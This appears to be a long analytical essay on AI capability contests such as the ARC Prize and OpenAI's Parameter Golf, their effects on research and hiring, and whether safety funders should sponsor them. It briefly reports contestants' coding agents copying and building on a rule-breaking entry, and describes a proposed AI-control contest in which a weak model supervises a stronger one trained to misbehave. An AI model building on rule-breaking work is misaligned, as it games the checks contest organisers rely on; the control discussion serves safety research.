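If Chollet and Knoop are right, steering research can also speed it up. Suppose 10,000 people work on language models and 100 on a neglected approach, and each group's output grows with the square root of its size. If 100 people switch from language models to the neglected approach, its output rises by 41% while output on language models falls by only 0.5%. In absolute terms, the small group gains about eight times as much as the large group loses. The switch speeds up AI if a unit of progress on the neglected approach is worth more than about an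 eighth of a unit on language models. If the neglected approach contributes nothing, the switch slows AI down slightly.

Many experts once shared the organisers' doubts about language models. A forum post, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* (2025), cites a survey of 475 AI experts in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Later events count against the argument that outsiders had to supply the missing ideas. In the June 2024 interview, Chollet called deliberate reasoning "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI previewed o1 three months later, and Chollet and colleagues now rank its kind of reasoning with the invention of the transformer. AI may well have been short of an idea in 2024, but a secretive laboratory supplied it by building on a language model. Since then, similar systems have nearly saturated the ARC puzzles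 and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. It seems very unlikely that the rush into language models delayed AI by five to ten years.

### Did the prize change what people worked on?

In December 2024 ARC Prize wrote that there had been a "massive vibe shift" towards new ideas, partly thanks to the prize. Its examples were o1 and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. But DeepMind published AlphaProof the month after the contest opened, and o1 came two months after that. Both projects must have started before the contest did, so they are poor evidence that the prize contributed to the shift.

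Company behaviour gave the organisers better evidence. They knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC, and several large corporate laboratories told them about new internal projects. If these reports are accurate, the contest changed research agendas at organisations with far more money than the prize offered. However, the organisers didn't name the companies, and Chollet had said in June that big laboratories had already tried ARC and kept their bad results to themselves. The start-ups also stopped or slowed their earlier work, so the contest displaced other work as well as drawing new attention to ARC.

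Some independent researchers tried something different because of ARC. Case and Danger built their solver without neural networks to find out what deep learning is missing, then adapted it to recover equations from data in physics, the life sciences and business. The project would probably not exist in its present form without the ARC puzzles.

ARC seems to have mattered less to Mithil Vakde, an engineering physics graduate in Bangalore. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes how Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Vakde considers sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, the most important problem in AI, and chose ARC as a good way to test it. Without ARC, Vakde might have worked on the same problem with another test.

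The paper track has attracted more varied approaches than the score track. In 2025, paper awards went to tiny networks, evolutionary searches for programs and a system based on symbolic algebra. The two highest scores that year came from systems that either used language models or built on an earlier winner that did. The best paper that year won $50,000, twice as much as the best score, which suited a sponsor looking for new ideas. The far larger score prize of 2026 gave contestants a much stronger reason to use methods that already worked.

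### Do contests narrow research?

A popular target can also make research more uniform. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt goals that have too little scientific, engineering or social merit. One of its examples is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring researchers money and reputation even when the benchmark poorly predicts how a system will perform in use.

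They accept that ARC's organisers want to counter uniformity, but argue that ARC has become one more benchmark to chase, with extra publicity. They are therefore "somewhat skeptical" that its benefits outweigh the harm.

This is a reasonable worry, but the paper is an argument and doesn't measure what ARC's entrants would otherwise have studied. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point to the decades when researchers neglected deep learning while industry backed expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. But the ImageNet contest helped end that neglect, which suggests that a visible contest can break up a consensus as well as create one.

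*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Bernard Koch and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. It found that work within particular research areas increasingly relied on fewer datasets, and that a small number of elite institutions had introduced many of the most used ones. A benchmark's designers can therefore have a lot of influence over a field. Most of those datasets became popular without a prize, so the study doesn't show that prizes caused the concentration.

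A contest can broaden a field and still make its own entrants' work more alike. If 50 people leave language-model research to work on grid puzzles, the field becomes a little more varied. But they can all see the leaderboard, and many will copy whoever is at the top. In Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in 2026, many entries were small changes to leading ones, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. When an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other contestants' coding agents sometimes copied the invalid idea and built on it.

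### Where contestants went

The speedrun is the clearest case of a contest leading towards a job at a frontier laboratory. Keller Jordan, who ran it and helped to create the Muon optimizer there, is now a researcher at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted in the article, describes the past decade's attempts to replace the standard optimizer as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses", so few researchers can list an optimizer that people use on their CVs. But Jordan's earlier speed records in image recognition might have been enough for a laboratory to hire him.

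The ARC team MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, also ended up at a laboratory, though not a frontier one. It shared first place in the 2023 contest and had the highest score in 2024, at 55.5%, but lost the $25,000 first prize because it refused to publish its code. In 2025 the leaderboard that Chollet and colleagues used listed the team as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs", and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest a year later.

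MindsAI's refusal to share its code looks like the adverse selection that Khan found among English inventors. The organisers admitted in 2024 that their incentive for opening code was "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups.

Other winners kept working on ARC or already had jobs in AI. Michael Hodel won in 2022 and then wrote a programming language for solving ARC puzzles. The 2025 winners worked at NVIDIA. So far, ARC has not led to hiring like that from the driverless-car races, where Google recruited the core team for a new project.

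A job at a frontier laboratory is usually worth much more than a contest prize. Yi-Chia Chen won roughly $450,000 in the 2026 ARC contests, which was exceptional. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement for people at the start of their careers, offers a base salary of $295,000 plus company shares. Chen's winnings equal about 18 months of that base salary. An ambitious student could easily gain more from being noticed by a laboratory than from the prize money.

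### Contests that companies run to recruit

OpenAI made recruitment an explicit goal of its Parameter Golf contest. The contest ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026, according to its official terms. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train the best language model they could. The model and its training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. More than 1,000 people sent in more than 2,000 entries.

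In its Parameter Golf contest, OpenAI offered computing and a chance of a job rather than a large cash prize. Its partner Runpod supplied $1 million in computing credits. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reports that top performers might get interviews and that OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers in June. The contest's documentation, copied in Mintlify's *Parameter Golf*, states that many OpenAI researchers first stood out in mathematics and programming competitions.

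Runpod describes OpenAI's contest as a way to reach researchers who wouldn't come through the usual recruitment process. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wanted to see whether candidates could "come up with creative ideas in a sandbox setting". In its account afterwards, the company called the contest a "meaningful talent discovery surface" but didn't name anyone it had hired.

Coding agents make such a contest harder to judge. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using them, and on some days OpenAI received hundreds of entries, so it built an AI system to pick out those that needed human review. An impressive entry could reflect the contestant's judgement, the agent's persistence or an idea from somebody else's entry, so a recruiter would need to find out who had the idea. Prime Intellect saw such persistence in the optimizer speedrun, where one agent kept adjusting the same settings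 for hours.

### Would laboratories have hired them anyway?

OpenAI evidently had other ways to find unusual candidates before Parameter Golf. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) describes a six-month paid residency for people from fields such as physics and neuroscience. Inc.'s *What leaders can learn from OpenAI's hiring challenge* presents OpenAI's Will DePue as a model nontraditional recruit. He dropped out of college, learned much of his machine learning from Andrej Karpathy's videos, and now runs a research team that includes several people with no formal training in the subject.

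The job advertisement also suggests a large overlap between contest winners and people OpenAI would want to hire anyway. OpenAI asked for top competitors in mathematics or programming, strong performers in its own challenges, or mathematicians and physicists. Someone who does very well in Parameter Golf could easily also qualify in another way.

A fixed number of jobs would limit the effect further. If OpenAI had ten places and would have filled them all without the contest, the contest only changed who was hired. The gain is then only the difference between those people and the ones OpenAI would have hired otherwise.

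Researchers could test whether winning a prize changes careers by comparing people who just won one with people who just missed. Contest scores can be very close. Fourth and fifth place in the 2025 ARC contest, for example, were 0.14 percentage points apart. When the gap between the last paid place and the first unpaid one is that small, the result depends heavily on luck, so the two contestants should be about equally able. Researchers could collect such pairs from many Kaggle contests and check where each person worked three years later. If winners joined frontier laboratories more often, the prize was probably the reason.

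The study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people who narrowly missed a prize joined a frontier laboratory within three years, and winning raised that share to 15%. Detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 700 people in each group, and so nearly 700 contests if each supplied one person on either side of the cut-off. Taking three people from each side would reduce the number of contests to about 230, but the people compared would be less alike.

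Even then, the result would cover only the effect of winning, because both groups had entered, learned from the contest and perhaps impressed an employer. To measure the effect of the contest itself, a sponsor could award computing credits by lottery among applicants who can't afford to take part without them. Researchers would then follow everyone who applied. The activities of those who lost the lottery would also show what entrants gave up to compete, which can't be learned from counting teams.

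### What a few hires add

If a contest gives a laboratory with 2,000 researchers one more of average ability, its labour rises by 0.05%. In the model Tadepalli uses, this speeds up software progress by about 0.03% if computing stays the same, which saves 2.4 hours over a year.

That is more than the 55 minutes that spending the whole $2 million ARC purse on extra research could save, but it assumes that the person would not otherwise have joined any frontier laboratory. If the contest only led the laboratory to choose someone 20% more productive than the next applicant, the saving is about half an hour a year. Hiring someone who would otherwise have joined a rival may not speed up frontier AI as a whole.

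These figures could shrink as AI systems do more of the research. If AI does half of a laboratory's work, one more person adds half as much to the total. But a researcher with good ideas can now have agents test many of them at once. Prime Intellect's agents were good at tuning and poor at inventing, which suggests that inventive people could become more valuable for a while. In the same model, someone 20 times as productive as the average researcher would save two days a year.

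Contests are most likely to matter if they occasionally find someone like Jordan, but that person's best-known idea is a poor measure of what a laboratory gains by hiring them. Muon's code was already public, so OpenAI could use it without hiring Jordan. Hiring him gave OpenAI his help in applying the method and whatever he invents next. While he worked in the open, every laboratory could use his ideas, but his next optimizer may help only OpenAI.

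## Whether safety-minded funders should sponsor capability contests

People who worry about AI risk have mostly paid for tests rather than winning systems. They usually argue that the public needs to know what AI can do. Critics usually reply that a good test also gives laboratories something to aim at.

### Four cases

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, and it later gave out $25 million. Open Philanthropy thought existing tests could not settle whether agents could soon do professional work, cause mass destruction or speed up AI research. It wanted tasks hard enough that a high score would worry a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone who feared disaster. It refused to fund projects whose main aim was to build a better agent.

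The funder accepted that such benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were larger. Its staff had first surveyed 47 senior people working on AI risk, and 25 of the 30 who replied were positive. The survey was meant to guard against the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will probably take it, even if most of the others think it unwise. The survey was a sensible precaution, but a survey of opinions can't measure how much a benchmark speeds up AI development.

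In July 2024, the forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected that two of the grants, worth about $1.6 million together, had gone to professors who also build agents, one of whom had co-founded a company to do so. A commenter replied that it can be worth paying such people for useful work, especially when the funder can easily check the result, and that the work might even take time away from their agents. He also thought a new benchmark mostly replaces other targets researchers would have aimed at, but adds to what the public knows. The point about replacing targets seems right for laboratories, which have plenty of them. The commenter was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected that most projects of this kind turn out underwhelming.

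Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did something closer to entering a capability contest. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, from June 2024, describes how he had OpenAI's model write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that worked on the puzzle's examples. The method solved half of a sample of the public test puzzles. The work took six days and cost about $40,000. The method could not win the prize because it used a closed model and too much computing.

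Greenblatt started the project after a colleague told him he could surely beat the best existing score with a language model. He argued afterwards that the result counted against François Chollet's claim that these models learn nothing while they work on a problem, and that people who underestimated the models might also underestimate the danger. One reader called the post blatant capabilities work and asked him to consider deleting it. Greenblatt replied that he had considered whether it would speed up AI, and that his main concern was hype, which seemed tolerable. He had written in the post that he would not have published it if he expected it to advance AI substantially. His forecast that language models would soon do much better on ARC held up well, since o3 passed 75% six months later. This is some evidence that a capability demonstration can give a useful warning, but it doesn't show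 that anyone acted on the warning.

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI offered money for exam questions that AI systems could not answer. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* promised $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. CAIS explained that models had reached the ceiling of the popular tests, so people could no longer track how far the models were from expert level. It refused questions about weapons and virology, and kept some questions private to catch models that had memorised the public ones. The finished exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, according to Epoch AI.

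There was no prominent complaint at the time that the exam would speed up AI. Its best-known problem was wrong answers in the answer key. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Scale AI did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

The fiercest dispute was over FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, which gets much of its money from safety-minded donors. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on it, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that Epoch AI had kept this quiet until the day of the announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned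 300 problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. It could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but often did not.

Some of the anger was about honesty, but critics also argued that access to the problems could speed up development. A laboratory that holds the problems can try them on every small experimental model and keep whatever changes raise the score. It learns much less if an outside evaluator reports only one score for each finished model. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, but that promise does not cover using them to choose between experimental changes. OpenAI had many other hard problems to test with, so the gain was probably small. But the critics were right to worry about how often and how early a laboratory can use a test.

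Epoch AI had approached several other funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. An outsider estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. A safety-minded donor could have afforded that and withheld the solutions from every laboratory. In this case, the alternative to a safety-minded sponsor was a frontier laboratory.

### The case for abstaining

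Funders can give four reasons for not sponsoring capability contests: faster progress leaves less time for safety research, contests speed up progress somewhat, a safety group's sponsorship signals approval of the race and draws people into it, and the money could do more good elsewhere.

The claim about time is mostly right, but it depends on people using the time well. In Gan's model, delay helps only because safety researchers keep learning, and a year of their work reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. Some safety research also requires studying advanced models, so a day of acceleration may take away less than a full day of preparation.

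Contests also speed up frontier AI, but usually very little. A $2 million purse buys less than an hour of extra frontier research. The effect is larger when laboratories adopt a contestant's method, as several Chinese developers did with Muon, but few contests produce a method like that. A contest that pays for test questions produces no method for laboratories to adopt, so it can speed up AI only by giving them a better target.

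There is little evidence that contests bring many people into frontier laboratories who would not have joined anyway. The worry about approval is better supported. Some of FrontierMath's contributors probably thought they were helping to build warning signs, and said or implied afterwards that they would not have helped with a laboratory's product. A reputation for caring about safety can therefore attract work that ends up helping laboratories compete. Telling contributors who is paying would solve most of this problem.

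Sponsorship can also bring people into safety research. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's two grants to professors thought $1.5 million would be poor value if it brought one extra person into the field within a year, and almost certainly good value if it brought ten (about $150,000 each). Nobody has published a count of how many people the grants brought in.

The argument that the money has better uses is the hardest to answer, because it applies even if contests do no harm. In *AI safety prizes*, a set of proposals from July 2026, Delaney sees one advantage for prizes over grants here, because a donor whose investments are growing fast could fund more than twice as much by waiting to pay. One reader replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a $2 million prize next year is worth only $1 million to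 an entrant today, so it motivates no more work than $1 million would now.

### The case for sponsoring

Funders who want to sponsor a contest sometimes say that its effect on the frontier is negligible. This defence works only if the benefit they expect comes from something other than advancing the frontier, such as information, because a contest too weak to affect frontier AI is also too weak to supply the new ideas that organisers such as ARC Prize hope for.

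A better argument for sponsoring contests is that they show how capable frontier models are, but this supports funding tests more than prizes for high scores. Laboratories already publish their results on well-known benchmarks that offer no prize money, so a sponsor can get this information without rewarding anyone for improving the models.

The case for sponsoring a test also depends on who it is supposed to warn. Some campaigners for a pause no longer expect a striking score to move lawmakers, because most people know too little about AI to interpret one. Others reply that experts need the scores for their own planning. Open Philanthropy pointed to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts who were worried about AI and experts who were not forecast similar benchmark scores but disagreed about the risk. More tests of the same kind would not have changed either group's mind.

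*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam, presents the exam as a set of closed-ended academic questions. Open Philanthropy had ruled out tests of that type in its 2023 funding call because they don't show whether an agent can carry out long, consequential tasks. The exam is useful for tracking what models know, but a sceptic could still say that a model with a perfect score might not be able to do a job. A funder who wants to warn people about AI would do better to pay for tests built from real work. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered grants of up to $5 million for such benchmarks, for better testing methods and for giving outside evaluators access to models.

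Sponsors also argue that open contests spread knowledge beyond a few firms. For example, researchers who study the inner workings of models are now using the best entries from the AIMO Prize. Closed models rarely give outsiders such access. But frontier laboratories and people who would misuse the code can read it too. Greenblatt wrote that he was ambivalent about advancing AI, especially where the advance would spread widely. The contests' open models are weaker than frontier models, which limits the harm, but what researchers learn from them may not hold for the most dangerous systems.

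### Differential development

In both arguments, AI progress is a single quantity that a funder can speed up or slow down. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative, which he called differential technological development. He argued that people have little hope of stopping a feasible technology for ever, but can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He concluded that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, it would be better for vaccines and sensors to arrive before new biological weapons.

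A contest passes this test if it brings protective work forward by more than it brings forward the dangerous capability. For example, a contest passes if it brings forward methods for catching a misbehaving AI by ten days and frontier AI by one day. It would fail if those numbers were reversed, even though it would still produce some safety research.

Safety work often has capability externalities, which are gains in general AI capability that come as a side effect. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes the model easier to sell and more useful for AI research. *Safetywashing* (2024) asks whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. If models score higher on a "safety" test whenever they get better at everything else, a prize for high scores on it is effectively a capability prize. A sponsor can check for this before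 offering any money by testing a range of existing models and seeing how closely their safety scores rise with their general ability. If the match is nearly perfect, the sponsor should find another test.

### A break-even example

Funders can weigh this choice more easily if they measure all the effects of sponsoring a contest in the same unit, such as days of safety preparation before advanced AI arrives. All the numbers here are illustrative.

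If progress is proportional to spending, a dollar speeds up safety research far more than capability research, because laboratories spend so much more on capabilities. Suppose a funder has $2 million and the world spends $500 million a year on AI safety research. Adding the $2 million would raise safety spending by 0.4% and move the work ahead by 0.4% of a year, or about 1.5 days. The same money in a capability contest would move frontier AI ahead by only 55 minutes.

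The contest could also produce a method that frontier laboratories adopt. If it does so with probability *p*, and the method brings frontier AI forward by 30 days, the expected acceleration in days is

*a* = 0.04 + 30*p*,

where 0.04 days is the 55 minutes. Assume that each day of acceleration costs one day of preparation. The contest may also warn people in time to prepare better, which is worth *w* days. If the money would otherwise have bought *s* days of safety work, sponsoring the contest is worthwhile when

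*w* > *a* + *s*.

The table shows how large the warning has to be.

| Chance of a widely adopted method | Expected acceleration | Break-even warning, money would otherwise fund safety research | Break-even warning, money would otherwise do nothing for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 days | 1.5 days | 0.04 days |
| 1% | 0.3 days | 1.8 days | 0.3 days |
| 5% | 1.5 days | 3.0 days | 1.5 days |
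| 10% | 3.0 days | 4.5 days | 3.0 days |

If the contest has a 1% chance of persuading governments or companies to take steps worth three extra months of preparation, the warning is worth about 0.9 days on average. When the chance that a method from the contest is adopted is 1% or less, that benefit justifies the contest for a donor who would otherwise have given the money to a museum, but not for one who would otherwise have funded safety research. If the chance of adoption is 5%, neither donor should sponsor the contest.

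If a contest has less than about a 5% chance of producing a method that gets adopted, the loss of the safety research its funding could have supported outweighs the harm from acceleration. A typical contest is probably well below that threshold, so most safety funders should worry more about wasting their money than about speeding up AI. A contest like the speedrun behind Muon is different, because the features that make it likely to produce something useful also make it more harmful from a safety perspective.

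The result depends heavily on the guesses. If safety research is short of good people, extra money might buy only half as much progress, or 0.7 days. The 0.9-day warning would then barely justify a contest that had no chance of producing an adopted method. If the world spends only $100 million on safety research, the same money would buy more than seven days of progress, and the contest would not be worth funding.

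Gan's model suggests that even a fraction of a day can matter. In its most dangerous case, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, another month of delay lowers that chance by about two percentage points. At that rate, a 55-minute delay has about a one in 40,000 chance of averting catastrophe. But if a day of acceleration removes a day of preparation, valuing time this highly raises the value of everything in the table by the same factor, which makes the choice more important without changing which option is better.

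### Paying for questions, delaying methods

In the example, a cheaper contest that produces no winning method does much better. Suppose a funder spends $500,000 on test questions, as CAIS and Scale AI did. The same money would have bought about 0.4 days of safety research. If laboratories aim at the test and this speeds up AI by 0.1 days, the warning has to be worth only 0.5 days to justify the project. The warning in the example is worth 0.9 days, so it justifies the project even for a donor who would otherwise have funded safety research, provided that the cheaper test gives as good a warning as the more expensive contest.

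But paying people for questions that AI gets wrong can also reward questions with incorrect official answers, which look very hard because even a model that solves them correctly gets no credit. FutureHouse blamed the errors in Humanity's Last Exam on this incentive. A sponsor could hold back half of each payment until a second expert had solved the question independently. That would cost more per question, but a smaller test with correct answers is better for warning people than a large one in which a fifth of the answers may be wrong.

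The sponsor also needs to control who sees the questions. The safest arrangement is for an independent evaluator to keep the solutions and test only finished models. Laboratories would then get a score but could not use the test to guide hundreds of small experiments. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving, a safety-minded funder, for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, by which time OpenAI already owned the original problems.

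Greenblatt criticised ARC Prize for excluding the best closed models and tightly restricting computing. If a system can do a task today at ten times the cost of a human, it will probably be much cheaper within a few years, so an expensive success is an early warning. A contest meant to give such warnings should therefore allow closed models and large budgets, and it need not require entrants to publish code. ARC's prize rules do the opposite on all three points, which suits its aim of spreading ideas. A funder has to decide whether it is paying for early warnings or for the spread of ideas.

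Where a contest does reward solutions, the sponsor could announce scores immediately but delay publishing the methods. If a laboratory would have found the winning method on its own 30 days later, a 30-day delay would remove all the acceleration caused by publishing it, while the public would still get the warning immediately. In practice the delay would remove less, because knowing that a problem has a solution makes it easier to find one, and a laboratory could hire the winner. The delay would also frustrate entrants who want credit for their work and slow down contestants who build on published code. It seems worth trying for contests about general training methods, but not for a solver that works only on coloured grids, where it would inconvenience entrants for almost no benefit.

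### Rewarding safety instead

Prizes suit goals that are clear and that the market underpays for, according to a review by Kudymowa and colleagues that Open Philanthropy commissioned. AI safety easily meets the second condition, because many of the people a catastrophe would harm are not anyone's customers. But its goals are often unclear, and Delaney's proposals are largely an attempt to find parts of the field with clear ones.

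Delaney is most hopeful about ways to verify how people use computing. The AI Futures Project has proposed modifying data centres so that they can run existing AI models but not train new ones. A sponsor could specify the device exactly and pay for a working prototype, or make an advance market commitment, promising to buy a certain number of devices at a fixed price. Kudymowa and colleagues caution that the pilot for such commitments helped manufacturers expand supplies of an existing pneumococcal vaccine, so it did not test whether the promise leads anyone to invent something.

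For AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it has bad goals, Delaney suggests a contest like the ARC Prize. Entrants would use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that researchers had trained to misbehave. They would win by catching the stronger model's harmful actions reliably enough within a fixed computing budget. The target is clear, but this contest could have a capability externality too, since a company with a good supervisor might feel able to release powerful agents sooner.

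Delaney doubts that anyone can write down in advance what would count as solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intend. A prize would therefore need a panel of experts to judge entries, and entrants might learn to impress the panel instead of solving the problem. Delaney also warns that prizes discourage people from sharing early results, and that a large one could pull researchers away from more important work. Critics see the same distortions in capability prizes, but alignment is a much smaller field, so each researcher drawn away leaves a larger gap.

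The clearest existing attempt to reward a safety property is a competition that grew out of a capability contest. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks entrants to judge whether a model's correct answer to a mathematics problem comes from sound reasoning or a fragile shortcut. The organisers make controlled changes to a problem the model has solved, and label its original success as not robust if it fails on most of the variants. Entrants predict this label using the model's internal workings, its outputs or both.

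The task is hard. In a trial on one model, a simple program that reads the model's internal state was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and one that uses signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the first result is only just better than chance. Progress here would help people choose between models that look equally good on an ordinary test. But sound reasoning is only one part of safety, and a model that reasoned very robustly towards a harmful goal would pass.

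The challenge also has a side effect on AI capabilities. To create the variants, the organisers wrote short programs that solve each problem for many different inputs. One, for example, calculates a length in a triangle from whatever side lengths it receives. The organisers planned to release the programs for the 150 training problems under a free licence. A developer could use them to generate large numbers of practice problems with answers that a computer can check, which are good material for training a model to reason. The effect is probably tiny, because there are only 150 problems and laboratories can write their own. But a funder should look for such side effects before paying for a larger version.

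In May 2026 the organisers were still waiting for a sponsor to confirm a $500 award for the best method in each of two tracks. They expected 20 to 40 good submissions, while the third round of the capability contest had drawn more than 4,000 teams. Teams could also apply for up to 10,000 hours on advanced chips. At $3 an hour, the full allocation would be worth $30,000, 60 times the award. For $100,000, a funder could raise each award a hundredfold, to $50,000, while the same sum would add 5% to the ARC purse.

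More money might not attract many more people, however. One commenter on the forum version of *AI safety prizes* thought that funders overrate large prizes and underrate finding entrants, making it easy to take part, and giving fast feedback. Another replied that money can help a new prize become prestigious. Both are probably right. In a contest with a $500 award, though, the money is far too small to be the main worry.

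### Does a slower frontier change the answer?

Calls to deliberately slow frontier development became much more common in 2026, but they have not yet produced any limit on speed. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan explains that it commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. A contest that speeds up AI today therefore does as much harm as it would have without the accord.

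Calls for a slowdown make sponsorship harder to defend in public. If a funder asks laboratories to slow down while paying outsiders to find faster methods, the laboratories can easily point out the inconsistency. This matters more for pacing than for most policies, because each company's main excuse for not slowing down is that others will carry on.

A binding limit would strengthen one argument against contests and weaken another. Suppose governments capped the computing that laboratories may use for research. A method that made training 1.4 times as efficient would let laboratories get 1.4 times as much out of the same allowance, so a contest for such methods would directly weaken the cap. But if the limit were a good one, each day of acceleration would matter less. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories could reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points by delaying one more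 month. Under the best common rule, they have already slowed so much that another month removes only 0.25 points. Capability contests are therefore most harmful now, with a fast race and no limit.

Contests could also supply some of what pacing needs. Regulators would need tests that show when a model has reached a dangerous level, and companies would need ways to check that their rivals were keeping to the rules. Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, and such a rule will be hard to agree on if nobody can verify compliance. This makes Delaney's prize for verification devices more valuable than it would be if nobody were considering a limit. The case for prizes is also strongest for goals like this one, which has a clear specification and which commercial customers have little reason to pay for.
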